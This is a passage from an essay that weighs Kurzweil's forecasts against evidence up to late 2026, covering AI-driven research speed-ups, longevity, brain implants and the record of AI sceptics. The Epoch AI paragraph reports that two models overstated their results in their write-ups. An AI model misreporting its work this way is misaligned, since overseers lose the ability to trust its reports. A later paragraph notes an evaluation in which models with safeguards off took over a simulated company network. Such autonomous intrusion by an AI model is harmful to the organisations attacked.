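Kurzweil's third claim requires machines to speed up the making of better machines. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, draws on the company's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders can't retrace the estimate.

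METR also analysed figures from OpenAI in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026). In those figures, the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. But Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026).

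The research group Epoch AI set a harder test in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had not seen, and it paid for thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models, which had prior information about the human method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

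METR and Epoch AI can both be right. Much of AI research is writing code, running experiments and fixing what breaks, and a machine can speed up this work without producing the ideas that make the experiments worth running.

Even a doubling of speed doesn't show that an explosion has begun, because each further improvement may be harder to make. Suppose a new generation of models takes 12 months to build, and each generation halves the time needed for the next. The total time, 12 + 6 + 3 + … months, never exceeds 24 months, so any number of generations would fit into two years. But if each generation is also twice as hard to improve as the one before, the two effects cancel and every generation takes 12 months. By December 2026 the feedback that Good described had started at some companies, but nobody knew whether it would speed up research faster than research became harder.

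### Bodies keep to a slower timetable

Kurzweil's predictions about the body have fared worst. He expects medicine to reach "longevity escape velocity", the point at which each year of research adds more than a year to a person's remaining life expectancy. In the 2000s he said this was about fifteen years away, and in 2024 he put it at around 2030 for the most diligent people. American life expectancy at birth was about 77½ years in 2005 and 79 in 2024. The longest life on record is still that of Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who died in 1997 at 122.

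In a 2007 article that Proudfoot quotes, Kurzweil wrote that by the 2030s people with nanobot implants would be "more non-biological than biological". The forecast is not yet overdue, but very little time remains, and the brain implants of 2026 are a long way from what he described. Neuralink, a company that Musk co-founded, has let paralysed people control a computer by thought. A surgical robot threads the device's 1,024 electrodes into the brain, which has about 86 billion neurons.

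In 2005, Kurzweil called the end of the 2030s a conservative estimate for mind uploading. In 2024, researchers published the complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. The human brain has about 600,000 times as many, and a wiring diagram leaves out much of what neurons do.

The success of AI is weaker evidence for these forecasts than it might seem. If engineers had built intelligent machines by scanning brains, as Kurzweil expected, they would have done much of the work that uploading requires. They used other methods, so machines can now prove theorems even though nobody knows how to copy a mouse's brain. AI may still speed up medicine, but new drugs have to go through trials in people, and it takes many years to find out whether a treatment adds twenty years to a life.

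The claim that superintelligence will be good comes with no date by which it can be tested, and the early evidence is mixed. In *Building Medical Superintelligence*, Microsoft AI (October 2026) reported that its system correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of a set of very hard simulated cases, compared with 36 per cent for physicians with reference materials. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, the UK AI Security Institute (December 2026) found that two OpenAI models with their safeguards off could take over a hardened but undefended simulated company network without human help.

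### The doubters' record

Doubters have an easier job than forecasters in one respect, because someone who says every January that human-level AI won't arrive that year will be right every year until it does. The doubts worth scoring are claims that machines will not do a specific thing, either ever or before a certain date.

Many of the doubts have proved wrong. Plebe and Perconti (2012), in *The Slowdown Hypothesis*, recall that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus bet in 1972 that computers would never come close to people at chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, a year earlier than Kurzweil had predicted. Dreyfus was still right about much of the AI of his day, which followed explicit rules and broke down outside them. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, include his critique among their five case studies.

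Plebe and Perconti argued that intelligence consists of many separate processes, and that progress on one reveals others that nobody had noticed. In their simulations, a new process appears every five or eight years and the distance to human performance hardly shrinks in a century. Research on vision did branch in this way. But they assumed that researchers must tackle each process separately, and large language models learned translation, programming and much else from a single kind of training. They also wrote that no artificial system could design a new algorithm, the ability that an intelligence explosion needs most. But in 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply certain 4 × 4 matrices in 48 steps, one fewer than the method mathematicians had known since 1969.

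The "mediocre novice" described by Bringsjord and his co-authors is also out of date, as is Lanier's expectation that bad software would hold the machines back. Raw Story's *The right-wing politics of the 'Singularity'* (2018) declared that belief in "even mildly human-like AI, requires considerable delusion". In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, published in 2022 a few months before ChatGPT came out, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argued that AGI was mathematically impossible and that machines would not master human language.

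Rodney Brooks, a roboticist formerly at MIT, is one of the few doubters to put dates on his predictions. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01*, Brooks (2019) began an annual review of these predictions, which run to 2050. He had predicted that no driverless taxi service would let passengers choose any pick-up and drop-off point, even within a limited area, before 2032. Waymo was offering this in several American cities by 2025, although its staff can still advise a car that gets stuck. He also predicted that no robot would seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048, and he may well be right.

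The most prominent recent doubter is Adam Becker, a science journalist who trained as an astrophysicist. In *More Everything Forever* (2025) he attacks what he calls the "ideology of technological salvation". He says its promoters turn every problem into a technical one, promise transcendence and make money from the ideology. He argues that exponential trends always end, that AGI is too vague a goal for anyone to be close to it, that Mars would be a terrible place to live and that uploading is a fantasy.

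Becker's doubts about bodies and planets still hold, and they rest on physics and biology rather than on the motives of the people he criticises. His doubts about machines have held up much less well. The book appeared three months after the best model scored 8 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, and within twenty months AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. He can still say that nobody agrees on what AGI means, but that is now a weaker reason to think the machines are far away.
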